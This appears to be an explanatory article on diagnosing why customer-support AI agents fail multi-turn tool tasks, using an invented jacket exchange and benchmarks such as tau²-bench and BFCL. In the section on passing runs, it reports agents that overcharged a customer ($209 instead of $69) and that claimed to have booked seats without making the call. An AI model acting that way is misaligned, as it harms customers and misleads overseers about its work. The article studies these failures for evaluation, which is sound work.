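# How to tell why an AI agent failed a multi-turn task: unclear requests, similar instructions or execution errors

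## A multi-turn tool task and three ways it can fail

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling software operations, usually over several exchanges with a user. Customer support is a typical job. The agent talks with a customer, looks up company records, and changes an order or booking when asked. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known correct results, and the main score is usually the share of tasks the agent completed.

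That share is useful for ranking agents but of little use for repairing them, because it counts every failure the same way. An agent can miss the correct result because the request was unclear, because the instructions for two operations were similar, or because it chose the right operation but carried it out wrongly. Assigning a failure, or a share of failures, to one of these causes is called attribution, and the usual measures offer little help with it. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations*, surveyed nearly 250 sources and concluded that current measures of task completion "generally lack detailed failure-mode analysis".

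### The jacket exchange

An invented shop has a support agent with three operations that change an order. `cancel_order` stops an order that has not shipped. `return_item` takes back a delivered item and refunds it. `exchange_item` swaps a delivered item for another version of the same product. The agent can also look up orders and products without changing anything. Researchers also call an operation a "tool" or a "function".

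Each operation takes arguments, which are the values the agent passes to it. For example, `exchange_item` needs the order number, the number of the item being returned and the number of its replacement. The agent chooses among operations using its instructions, which consist of the developer's text on what each operation does and when to use it, and the shop's written policy. The customer's request is not part of the instructions.

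A customer has received a black jacket in medium (item 1108, order 4471) and wants the same jacket in blue. The shop stocks the blue jacket in medium (item 1124) and large (item 1125).

When all goes well, the conversation takes three turns. A turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does before the next one. The customer asks to swap the black jacket for a blue one, and the agent asks for the order number. The customer gives it, and the agent looks up the order, finds two sizes in stock and asks which the customer wants. The customer answers "medium", and the agent calls `exchange_item` with 4471, 1108 and 1124. The messages, tool calls and results together make up the transcript, or "trajectory" in much of the literature.

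The usual way to judge such a run is end-state grading, in which a program compares the database after the conversation with the database as it should be. Here order 4471 should have the status "exchange requested", with item 1108 coming back and item 1124 going out. The run scores one if the two databases match and zero otherwise. This method lets the agent phrase its messages as it likes and look things up in any order. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a benchmark of this type partly because comparing databases removes subjectivity from the grading.

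### Three failed runs

Suppose the customer writes only "sort out the jacket" and gives the order number when the agent asks for it. The agent interprets the message as a complaint and calls `return_item`. The customer gets a refund instead of the blue jacket they wanted.

In another run, the customer clearly asks to swap the item for a blue one, but the developer has described both `return_item` and `exchange_item` only as "sends an item back". The agent again calls `return_item`.

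In the last run, the request is clear and the descriptions are distinct. The agent chooses `exchange_item` in the first turn and tells the customer it will arrange an exchange. Two turns later, it passes 1125 instead of 1124, so a blue jacket ships in the wrong size.

| Run | Call that changed the order | Order 4471 afterwards | Score | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | `exchange_item`, 1108 for 1124 | Exchange requested, blue medium | 1 | None needed |
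| Unclear request | `return_item`, 1108 | Return requested | 0 | A clear request, or a question from the agent |
| Similar instructions | `return_item`, 1108 | Return requested | 0 | Distinct descriptions of the two operations |
| Wrong item number | `exchange_item`, 1108 for 1125 | Exchange requested, blue large | 0 | A check on the item number before the call |

Each failure needs its own repair. A shop cannot rewrite a customer's unclear message, but it can train or instruct the agent to ask what "sort out" means. If the agent understood the customer but could not tell two descriptions apart, editing one sentence might be enough. An agent that mixes up 1124 and 1125 needs a step that compares the item number with the size the customer gave, or a more reliable underlying model.

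Checking the database as well as the score identifies the wrong item number, but it can't separate the unclear request from the similar instructions, because both produce the same call and the same record. The transcript adds a clue, since "sort out the jacket" is obviously vague, but this doesn't prove that the request caused the failure. The shop in that run may also have used the phrase "sends an item back" twice, in which case either fault, or both, could have led to the refund.

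Running the task again with one thing changed shows which kind of failure occurred. A wording failure goes away when the user's request is made clear. A similar-instruction failure goes away when the developer makes the competing operations' instructions distinct or removes the competitors. An execution failure remains even when the request is clear and the agent knows the right operation. These working definitions leave some cases open, such as a failure that either of two changes would fix, and a formal definition of cause has to address them.

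### tau-bench and tau²-bench

Two families of tests dominate this field. One began with tau-bench, which Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched in June 2024. It had two domains, an airline and an online shop that closely resembles the jacket shop. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) revised both and added a third, technical support for a phone company.

The shop in tau²-bench has a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and there are 115 tasks. The agent has a written policy and 13 operations, seven that change the database and six that only read it. A second language model, the simulated user, plays the customer from a written brief. The brief sets out the reason for the call, what the customer knows and does not know, and how to react to what the agent offers. In one brief, the customer asks when an order will arrive, then tries to cancel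 only the air purifier in it, then the whole order, and gives up if the refund cannot go to a gift card. Under general guidelines, the model must paraphrase the brief, invent nothing, and give out information gradually as the agent asks for it.

The conversation is live, so the simulated user can answer any question the agent asks. The drawback is that the wording isn't fixed in advance. One run may open with a clear request and the next with something like "sort out the jacket". The simulated user can also depart from its brief, which is another source of error.

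Failures like those with the jacket could plausibly happen under the policy of the tau²-bench shop. Its rules for returns and its rules for exchanges both end with the customer receiving "an email regarding how to return items", although other sentences separate the two operations, so the overlap is much milder than in the invented shop. The policy also includes a warning not to confuse product numbers with item numbers. It allows only one exchange call per order, so an agent that had sent the large jacket could not correct the mistake with a second call. But the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes before any change to the database, so an attentive customer could catch the wrong size in time.

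The basic grading checks the final database and whether the agent told the customer what it had to. Barres and colleagues added conditions on the final state, plain-language conditions on the conversation, and a check that the expected calls occur in the transcript. Each task uses a subset of these added criteria. Checking the operation names would separate the wrong-item-number run from the other two jacket failures, but it would not separate the unclear request from the similar instructions, since the agent called `return_item` in both.

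End-state grading can also hide a failure altogether. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that in many tau²-bench tasks the policy requires the agent to refuse the request, and that scoring by outcome and scoring by behaviour diverge on exactly those tasks. This happens because the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that got lost and did nothing can pass just like one that applied the rule. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines a related problem on the original tau-bench, where runs reach the right result by a wrong procedure.

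The phone-company domain differs because the simulated user also has operations, 30 of them, such as switching airplane mode on or off, so the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 tasks by combining small faults and kept 114 as the standard set. They also ran these tasks in two altered settings. The first removes the user, and so the conversation, and gives the agent a written summary of the problem and control of every operation. The second keeps the user but gives the agent the full list of correct calls, so it doesn't have to choose operations. These settings are the closest the tau family comes to identifying why an agent failed.

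Scores have risen a good deal since then. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 passed 74% of the shop tasks, 56% of the airline tasks and 34% of the phone-company tasks on the first try. By 2026, according to Sierra, frontier models routinely passed 80% in all three. The company's latest version, tau³-bench, adds harder tests, with large collections of company documents and with live voice, and corrects errors in the older tasks. High scores make it harder to tell why an agent failed, because there are fewer failures to study. An agent that passes 80% of 115 shop tasks fails only 23 per round, which is a very small sample to divide among three causes.

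### The multi-turn tests of the Berkeley leaderboard

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard takes nearly the opposite approach to the user. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, call it the de facto standard for evaluating function calls. Most of its parts involve no conversation, but the multi-turn part has 800 items, built on eight simulated services that include a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. The user's messages in this part are scripted, so every agent gets the same ones in the same order, whatever it replies.

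In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) read the grading code. After each turn, the checker runs a reference list of calls on a second copy of the services and compares the two copies. It also requires every result from the reference calls to appear among the agent's results so far. Extra calls are not penalized as long as the visible state still matches. An agent fails the item if it makes no calls in a turn where the reference list has one.

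The items fall into four categories of 200 each. The base and long-context categories give the agent everything it needs. The other two leave something out at first, and *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work turn by turn. In the missing-argument category, the user's request lacks a required value, which the script supplies in the next turn. The jacket customer would ask to exchange the jacket in order 4471 without naming a colour, then add "the blue one, in medium" a turn later. In the missing-function category, the request is complete but the benchmark withholds a required operation. The shop's agent would receive the full request without `exchange_item` in its list, and a fixed message in the next turn would announce that the operation was now available. In both categories, the agent should change nothing until it has the missing value or operation.

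The checker never tests whether the agent asks for the missing information. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the reference for that turn contains no calls, so the checker has nothing to compare and skips to the next turn. An agent that guesses a colour fails the item only if the guess spoils the state that a later turn depends on. The maintainers added a check for this turn on October 31, 2024, but removed it eight days later because they preferred to test whether the agent performs correctly once it has the missing information.

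Because of the script, an agent that stops to ask "shall I go ahead?" also gets no answer, and it fails because it made no call in that turn. Kovalenko and Redchych counted 734 reference turns in the base category, and 322 of them include a step such as deleting something, sending a message or placing an order without any confirmation. The tau²-bench shop requires its agent to ask before taking such steps, but an agent that does so in the Berkeley tests fails. A zero there may therefore mean that the agent asked for confirmation, rather than that it failed for any of the three causes.

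Execution failures are easier to identify, because many test items state the request in full. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a Berkeley item in which the user wants to buy 150 shares of a company at the market price. An agent can correctly call `place_order` and still fail by inventing a price instead of looking it up, passing "Sell" for "Buy", or entering 1,500 shares. These are the same kind of error as ordering the jacket in the wrong size.

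The most useful feature of the Berkeley tests for attribution is that the items come in matched pairs, as Liu and Han point out, although the official score ignores this. If the one empty turn is removed from a missing-argument or missing-function item, the remaining reference calls match those of a base item turn for turn, apart from a few flawed items. This allows a controlled comparison between a complete request and the same request with a single piece missing. Neither family of tests offers such a pair for instructions. Barres and colleagues tried two versions of the phone-company policy, but the second spelled out the troubleshooting steps in more detail; it did not make two operations easier or harder to tell apart. An agent that confuses `return_item` with `exchange_item` because of a shared phrase gets a zero in either family, as for any other failure, and a tester has to edit the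 descriptions and run the same task again to find the reason.

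## Deciding what counts as the cause and building the test tasks

### Defining a cause by its repair

The working definitions treat a failure as something that goes away when a tester repairs the fault behind it. Agents vary from run to run, so an exact definition has to use probabilities. A fault causes failures on a task to the extent that repairing it alone, with everything else fixed, raises the probability that the agent completes the task:

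gain of a repair = P(success with the repair) − P(success without it)

Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, define "net gain" this way for a narrower kind of repair, which replaces one action in a failed run. They subtract the second term because the original action might succeed on a rerun anyway, and a repair should get credit only for the success it adds. Suppose the jacket agent receives "sort out the jacket" and still completes the exchange in four runs out of ten, because it sometimes asks what the customer means. If a clear request raises that to nine in ten, the gain is 0.5 rather than 0.9.

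Testers can't get this number by reading transcripts. A survey, *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), notes that most attribution methods infer responsibility from recorded runs, which can point to plausible faults but can't show that changing one would have changed the outcome. Intervening gives stronger evidence, but the tester needs an environment they can alter and replay. Irreversible actions, outside services or cost may rule that out in a live system. A simulated shop avoids most of these problems because the tester can restore the database before every run.

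The working definitions include the repairs for wording and similar-instruction failures. To repair an execution failure, the tester supplies the correct call, which in this example is `exchange_item` with the arguments 4471, 1108 and 1124.

Supplying the finished call would fix nearly any run, including those of the two wrongly refunded jackets, because the agent would then need neither a clear request nor good descriptions. The repair therefore identifies an execution failure only if the request is already clear and the agent already knows which operation to use. A tester can check this by first naming the operation without its arguments. If the agent still passes 1125, the remaining fault lies in execution. The phone-company setting in which Barres and colleagues gave the agent every correct call has the same limitation, since scores there could rise because the operation was easier to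 choose or because the arguments were supplied.

Whether a repair works can also depend on which agent continues the task afterwards. Liao and Liang chose repairs for a small model in a simulated household, using either its own reruns or those of a model twice its size. The small model's success probability was 0.25 lower when they used the larger model's reruns than when they used its own. On tau²-bench, with a different pair of models, the drop was only 0.03, but choosing with the agent's own reruns beat a random choice by just 0.10, which left little room for a larger drop. It is safest to try each repair on the agent under test, with the same prompt and settings.

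### Why one rerun is not enough

A single passing rerun is weak evidence that a repair worked. If the agent succeeds in 40% of runs with or without the repair, one rerun will pass 40% of the time even though the repair is useless. Requiring at least two passes in three reruns would still accept this repair 35% of the time. Liao and Liang tested several published acceptance rules, including these two, and found that they lowered the success probability by 0.23 to 0.58 compared with estimating each repair's gain and choosing the repair with the largest. One reason is that the rules don't rank the repairs they accept.

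An agent's score can vary widely between runs of the same task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, resets the software to an identical state before every run, yet three runs of one task scored from 0.000 to 0.679. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a set of 500 tasks. When they repeated the whole set ten times with nothing changed, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation remained even when they set the models' temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness in how models choose words, because the software that serves the models introduces small numerical differences. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these early differences grew into different strategies.

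The tester therefore has to run both the repaired and unrepaired versions of the task many times. When the success rate is near one half, the 95% margin of error on the gain is about ±0.31 with 20 runs of each version, and still about ±0.14 with 100. Pooling many tasks narrows the margin for the agent as a whole but gives less information about any one task. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many runs are needed to detect an effect of the expected size.

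Where the rerun starts also matters. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps the early steps of a failed run, has the agent decide one step again and lets it continue from there. Because the agent also remakes every later decision, repeating an irrelevant early step can rescue a run by giving the agent another try at the step that mattered. Shah therefore places the cause at the latest step where deciding again still improves the outcome by more than chance would explain. A vague request and a shared description are present from the beginning, so for those faults it is simpler to rerun the whole conversation with and without the repair.

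### When two faults act together

The hardest cases have two faults at once. For example, a customer asks a shop's agent to "sort out the jacket", the developer has described both `return_item` and `exchange_item` as "sends an item back", and the agent issues a refund.

Either repair alone may be enough. If the customer clearly asks to swap the jacket, the agent picks `exchange_item` by its name despite the poor description. If the tool descriptions are distinct, one mentioning a refund and the other a replacement, the agent recognizes that the vague message fits both and asks the customer to clarify. Each repair alone has a gain close to 1, so adding the gains would count the same failure twice.

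The task may also have needed both repairs to succeed. If only the descriptions are improved, the agent still mistakes the vague message for a complaint, and if only the request is clarified, it still picks the wrong one of two operations with the same description. Each repair alone has a gain of 0, so someone who tried them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither the wording nor the instructions affected the refund.

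Shah describes the same problem for steps within a run and resolves it with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. With two faults, the tester measures the gain from each repair twice, once before making the other repair and once after, and averages the two. Shah checked the method on an artificial run that ended badly only if two steps both went wrong. It assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 of a total effect of 0.91 and almost nothing to a third, irrelevant step. For the jacket, the average is one half for each fault whether either repair suffices or both are necessary. The average therefore doesn't show the shop whether fixing the descriptions alone would solve the problem or achieve nothing, so the tester should report the separate gains next to it.

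Some failures have no single cause. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, studied teams of cooperating agents and found that several different repairs could each fix the same failed run. They concluded that blaming one step or one agent is often ill-posed. Their system treats each claim about the cause as a hypothesis, edits the suspected message or plan, and reruns the task from that point. It confirmed or refuted 30–60% of its hypotheses this way and left the rest undecided.

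### Cause and responsibility

Identifying the cause of a failure does not settle who was at fault. A clear request would have prevented the refund, so by the definition above the wording caused it. But customers write things like "sort out the jacket", and the agent could have asked one question before refunding the money. Telling the agent to ask is another way to repair the same failure, and that repair has its own gain.

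Reruns can't settle which of them should have acted differently, because that depends on what the shop can reasonably expect of each. One workable rule is to hold the agent responsible for a wording failure if it could have got the missing information by asking and the policy allowed the question. Under this rule, an agent in tau²-bench is usually responsible, since the simulated user can answer. An agent in the Berkeley tests is harder to blame, because the script continues the same way whatever the agent asks. For a similar-instruction failure, the developer who wrote the descriptions is mainly responsible.

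Ma and colleagues describe a failure for which they judged it inappropriate to blame either of two agents alone. A supervising agent told a web-browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated control instead of reporting the problem. An evaluation can avoid having to choose between them by recording cause and responsibility separately. For the refund, it would record "wording" as the cause and "agent, did not ask" as the responsibility.

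### The four test conditions

Two levels of request and two levels of instructions make four conditions. The tester runs every task the same number of times in each condition.

| Condition | Customer's opening message | Descriptions of `return_item` and `exchange_item` | Faults that could cause a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear request, distinct instructions | "I'd like to swap my black jacket for the same one in blue, size medium" | "Takes an item back and refunds it"; "Swaps an item for another version of the same product" | Execution |
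| Vague request, distinct instructions | "Sort out the jacket" | As above | Wording, execution |
| Clear request, similar instructions | "I'd like to swap my black jacket for the same one in blue, size medium" | "Sends an item back" for both | Instructions, execution |
| Vague request, similar instructions | "Sort out the jacket" | "Sends an item back" for both | Wording, instructions, execution, or a combination |

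Everything else stays the same, including the database, the correct end state, the agent, its settings and the customer's goal. When the request is vague, the simulated user still has the details (a blue jacket, size medium) and gives them if the agent asks. Without those details, the vague version would be a different and possibly unsolvable task.

The design measures the gain from a clear request twice, once with distinct instructions and once with similar ones. If the two gains differ, the faults interact. Testing each fault alone would miss this because no test would include both faults.

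When the request is clear and the instructions are distinct, most failures are execution errors, but the agent may still pick the wrong operation for some other reason. A few extra runs in which the tester names the operation will separate these cases.

For the four conditions, rewriting the descriptions is better than removing the competing operation. If the tester deletes `return_item`, an agent told to "sort out the jacket" has only one plausible operation left for a delivered item, so it may get the exchange right by elimination. The deletion would then have made up for the vague request as well as fixing the instructions.

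### Building tasks with one correct outcome

All of this assumes that the base version of each task, with a clear request and distinct instructions, is sound. If its answer key is wrong, a competent agent fails in all four conditions and the tester counts the failures as execution errors. On the *Benchmark* page of its public leaderboard for agents, Princeton HAL warns that 24 of the 50 original tau-bench airline tasks have known problems. These include wrong passenger details in the key, keys that cancel flights the policy forbids cancelling, underspecified descriptions and dates already in the past. Princeton HAL now offers a cleaned set of the other 26 tasks.

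A base task should have exactly one correct end state. The jacket task has one only because the customer's brief specifies medium. If the brief said only "blue", shipping either 1124 or 1125 would be defensible, but an agent would pass only if it chose the one the key's writer had in mind.

Policies can leave the same kind of gap. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) examined each clause of the tau²-bench airline and shop policies before looking at any run. Cao checked whether the clause covers the situation, deals with edge cases, combines with other clauses in only one way, and relies on something unstated. Cao found 17 gaps, five of which affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. In one, the policy forbids changing flights on a basic economy ticket but lets any customer change cabin, and it does not specify whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight.

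OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 32% of runs on the affected tasks, compared with 65% on the rest, while two other models dropped only about five percentage points each. The figures for the affected tasks come from 28 runs per model on seven tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Results on these tasks also varied more from run to run, so a tester needs more reruns. The shop policy had two gaps, but neither affected a task, because the shop's software rejects a second change to an order however the agent interprets the policy. Cao suggests that the airline's rules are too complex for software to enforce this way, but cautions that two domains are not enough to confirm it. Still, a tester who can choose would do well to build base tasks on operations that reject invalid calls.

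Cao distinguishes these gaps from plain errors in the key. If the key's action follows one of several valid readings of the policy, the policy needs tightening or the grader should accept more than one outcome. If no reading permits the key's action, the key needs replacing. Fixing a gap task by task can produce contradictions. The tau³-bench maintainers revised all seven affected tasks but left the policy unchanged. Two of those tasks depend on whether the cabin upgrade is allowed, and the maintainers allowed it in one and refused it in the other.

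Once the answer key is written, other people should solve the task without seeing the key. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a good task as one where two domain experts would independently reach the same pass/fail verdict, and suggests asking whether they could pass it themselves. For the jacket task, two people would receive the customer's brief, the policy, the operations and the database, and write down the calls they would make. If both end with order 4471 marked for an exchange of 1108 for 1124, and that matches the key, the task stays. If one chooses a refund, the base task is already ambiguous, and adding a vague request or similar descriptions would measure nothing useful.

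A script can check that the task is solvable by running the reference calls on a fresh copy of the database and confirming that the grader returns a pass. The tester can then check that the grader fails the refund, the large jacket and a run where the agent did nothing. If the correct outcome is a refusal, the grader can't fail the run where the agent did nothing, so base tasks for this purpose should require a change to the database.

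Test tasks need human review as well as automatic checks. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents with emotional customers, replayed its reference solutions in this way and also reviewed all 580 tasks by hand, finding 101 that needed correction, about one in six. A person also took the agent's place on selected tasks that every model had failed in every run, and completed them with the same kind of tool calls.

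Tasks that no agent passes deserve extra attention. Anthropic advises that, with frontier models, a 0% pass rate over many runs usually means the task is broken. One of Cao's seven airline tasks had no passes in 12 runs across three models. In its answer key, the customer gets a compensation certificate, but the models read the policy as allowing one only after a change or cancellation.

### Grading the end state or the calls

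End-state grading accepts any route to the correct result, but it can still reject a good outcome that the answer key's writer did not foresee. Anthropic describes a tau²-bench flight task that its Claude Opus 4.5 model failed because it found a loophole that served the customer better than the expected answer. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer in 165 tau-bench tasks and rated the agent afterwards. The survey distinguished "could not be done under the policy" from "task completed", a difference that a single pass mark does not record.

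Passing runs can also contain undetected failures, which are the greater concern for attribution. *Beyond Task Completion* reports on three models running the tau-bench shop and airline tasks four times each. A language model judge checked every run on six points: whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of passing runs, depending on the model and domain, failed on at least one point. People manually reviewed all 131 flagged airline runs and agreed with the judge on about 95% of them.

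Some of the violations were serious. One customer agreed to pay $69 for a cabin upgrade, and the agent charged $209. The run passed because the upgrade was the right change and the database matched the answer key. In another run, the agent promised three customers business-class seats and got confirmation, but never made the tool call. That run also passed, because the answer key contained no change.

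Counting violations as failures can also change which model looks better. In the shop, Mistral-Large-3 passed 68% of runs and Kimi-K2-Thinking passed 61%, but only 16% of Mistral's runs and 27% of Kimi's passed with no violation. In the four-condition design, end-state grading counts a hidden failure as a success in every condition, so a repair that removes the failure shows no gain. The $69 quote was a kind of execution error, but end-state grading would leave it out of the execution share.

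The alternative is to compare the agent's calls with a reference list, which shows where a run first went wrong. But a strict comparison counts harmless differences as errors, such as looking up the product before the order. It also doesn't check what the agent said in its messages. The calls in the $69 run were correct, so call grading would have passed it too, and only someone reading the messages would find the problem.

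Limiting the comparison to calls that change the database avoids most of the false failures. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that in tau-bench runs, each additional departure from the reference in such a call was associated with up to 92% lower odds of success in airline tasks and 96% in shop tasks. Because this is an association in recorded runs, it can't prove that any particular departure caused a failure, but it suggests which calls are worth checking. A sensible approach is to judge pass or fail by the end state, record the first database-changing call that differs from the reference, and have someone read a sample of the passing transcripts.

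### Finding flawed tasks from transcripts

Even carefully built tasks can have flaws that appear only when an agent attempts them. Reading thousands of transcripts by hand is impractical, so in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners, each a language model prompted to find one type of flaw. The scanners covered four types: the answer is available to the agent, a tool is broken, guessing can pass the task, or the task leaves out a requirement that the grader enforces. Human reviewers then graded a sample of the scanned transcripts, which came from several benchmarks, including tau²-bench.

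The best scanner for guessable tasks found 93% of the transcripts in which reviewers saw that flaw. Scanners were much weaker at finding unstated requirements, which matter most for base tasks because they make a correct agent fail. One model found 25% of these transcripts and another 45%, and counting a flag from either raised the figure to 61%. In a typical case, from a benchmark on reproducing published research, the grader expected "blue" as the colour of a line in a chart and rejected "light blue". Scanners also flagged many transcripts that reviewers considered sound, so a person has to check each flag before discarding a task.

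Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many clean transcripts it takes to rule out a common flaw. Suppose a flaw appears in 5% of transcripts and a human reader catches it 80% of the time. The reader then has a 4% chance of finding the flaw in any one transcript, and just under a 5% chance of finding nothing in 75. A scanner that catches only half the cases would need about 120 transcripts to give the same confidence. This calculation applies to the benchmark as a whole. If the 75 transcripts are spread over 50 tasks, one broken task could easily go unnoticed, and the agent will fail that task in all four conditions.

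Faults in the scoring code or the test environment often don't show up in the transcript. The tester can find these hidden faults only by running known good and known bad solutions through the grader.

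## Checking the simulated user for its own mistakes

The four-condition design assumes that the customer behaves the same way in every run apart from the opening message. If the customer makes a mistake, an agent that faithfully carries out the mistaken request fails the task, just as an agent that makes its own error does. A fixed script, a language model or a person can play the customer, and each affects the attribution of failures differently.

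### Scripts, simulated users and people

A script keeps the customer's side identical in every run, but, as in the Berkeley tests, an agent that asks what "sort out the jacket" means gets no answer. The vague request then causes failures that a single answer would have prevented, so the tester overestimates how many failures come from unclear wording. Scripts work best when the request is complete from the start, for instance when the tester is measuring execution errors.

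A simulated user can answer the agent's questions cheaply. Barres and colleagues paid about six cents per conversation for theirs in 2025. But the model playing the user may depart from its instructions by inventing an order number, mentioning the size before the agent asks, or ending the conversation too early.

Human participants write the way customers do, but they are slow. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) expected participants in *Lost in Simulation* to need 35–40 minutes for four shop conversations. At that rate, running 50 tasks 20 times in each of the four conditions would take about 600 hours. Participants also differ from one another, so the tester needs more runs to detect the same effect. Some don't follow the brief. Zhou and colleagues had a language model check whether each participant had played the part and answered the survey properly, and dropped the conversations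 that failed. To test this check, one of the researchers judged 51 conversations by hand and found that 11 fell short.

Conditional rules are a compromise between a script and a free simulated user. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), which extends tau-bench to customer support at a bank, uses them for its simulated user. In one task, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer reveals that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. The model playing the customer improvises whatever the rules don't cover. For the shop's jacket task, the rules might be to ask for an exchange if the agent asks what "sort out" means, and to answer "medium" if it asks for the size. If the opening message were also fixed, the parts of the conversation that decide the outcome would stay nearly constant between runs.

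### How often simulated users make mistakes

Someone has to read the conversations to find out how often a simulated user departs from its instructions. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each conversation in a sample from tau²-bench, with GPT-4.1 playing both the agent and the user. An error was critical if it made the task impossible to complete and benign otherwise. For example, a request that contradicted the customer's goal could be a critical error. Shi and colleagues used similar definitions and had two annotators with customer service experience read two conversations for each of 97 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the simulated user.

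| Test | Conversations | With critical errors | With only benign errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau²-bench, airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) |
| tau²-bench, shop | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) |
| tau²-bench, phone company | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) |
| τ-Knowledge, bank | 194 | 4 (2%) | Not given |

The table of tau²-bench figures lists three critical errors in the phone-company domain, and the main text gives 6%, so the table's caption appears to be wrong that there were none.

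Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rate in the phone company domain to the simulated customer having a mock phone whose status it can read, which leaves the model less to make up. That is plausible, but the samples are small enough that chance could explain the difference. The 95% intervals run from about 2% to 16% for the phone company and from 6% to 24% for the shop.

A rate of critical errors is hard to interpret without the agent's failure rate. GPT-4.1 failed 26% of the shop tasks. Since a critical error by definition prevents success, errors in 12% of conversations could account for nearly half of those failures. In the phone-company domain, where GPT-4.1 failed 66% of tasks, a 6% rate would account for about one failure in eleven. The best agent in τ-Knowledge failed roughly three tasks in four, so errors in 2% of conversations could account for only a small share of its failures.

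The same simulated user therefore becomes a bigger problem as agents improve. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of the tau tests, used a language model to assign each failure to the agent, the simulated user or the evaluation itself. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, 63 of 342 shop runs failed. The language model assigned 36 of those failures to the simulated user, 23 to the agent and four to the evaluation. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, it assigned only 16 of 51 failures to the same simulated user. An audit done with one agent may not hold for another, because the simulated user responds to what the agent writes.

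Yano and colleagues compared several models for the role of simulated user, checking how natural their Japanese was and how consistently they followed instructions. They chose GLM-5.2 because it distorted the agents' results least. But they suspect it follows its guidelines less faithfully in Japanese than in English, so a tester who changes the language should audit the simulated user again.

In the four-condition design, the simulated user's mistakes can distort the count of execution errors much more than the measured gain from a clear request. Suppose a clear request raises the agent's success on the jacket task from 0.4 to 0.9, and the simulated user makes a critical error in 12% of runs whether or not the request is clear. Measured success becomes 0.35 and 0.79, so the gain shrinks from 0.50 to 0.44. But failures with a clear request and distinct instructions, which the tester would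 count mostly as execution errors, rise from 10% to 21%.

### Errors that helped or hindered the agent

The critical and benign labels don't identify errors that help the agent. If a simulated user gives away the answer, an annotator would mark the error benign because it doesn't prevent the agent from completing the task, even though it may be the only reason the agent passed. For attribution, it is more useful to label each departure from the brief by its effect on the result. A departure hindered the agent if the agent failed but would probably have passed with a customer who kept to the brief, and helped if the agent passed but would probably have failed with such a customer. Many departures, such as an invented remark about the weather, do neither.

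In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) sorted failed tau²-bench conversations by cause and gave examples of simulated-user errors that hinder the agent. In one, the agent had changed a shipping address and asked whether to change the speaker in the order too. The user answered "yes" but included the end-of-conversation marker in the same message, so the agent had no turn to make the change. In another, the user ignored the shop and told the agent to act as a Linux terminal.

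Errors that help the agent are harder to spot because they occur in passing runs, which testers seldom read. In the jacket example, the simulated user might open with "sort out the jacket" and then specify the blue one in medium before the agent has asked anything. The run passes, so the vague request appears harmless. A clear request already includes most of these details, so these errors mostly raise success in the vague conditions and make the wording gain look too small.

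A rerun can confirm whether the simulated user's error hindered or helped the agent. The tester returns to the point just before the error, replaces the mistaken message with one that fits the brief, and runs the rest of the conversation several times. If the agent's success rate rises, the error hindered it, and if the rate falls, the error helped.

Zhou and colleagues found that oversharing is common. In one task, a human participant playing a customer who wants to return an air purifier gave a name and postcode in a fragment, was unsure which order it was, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full, courteous sentences and finished in three. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but it succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models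 among the 31 simulated users, up to 77.8% of the time.

### What changes when people play the customer

Seshadri and colleagues tested whether people and simulated users lead to the same diagnosis, using 18 shop tasks from tau-bench with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated user, then took three tasks at each level of success, from zero to five successful runs. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each played the customer in four tasks, two harder and two easier. The researchers removed names and hints of personality from the briefs so that people would write as themselves.

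Afterwards the researchers labelled 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people by hand, matching the two sets for difficulty.

| Who was at fault | Failures with simulated users (of 45) | Failures with people (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | 18 (40.0%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| The agent | 22 (48.9%) | 11 (24.5%) |
| Customer and agent together | 1 (2.2%) | 5 (11.1%) |
| Something else | 4 (8.9%) | 1 (2.2%) |

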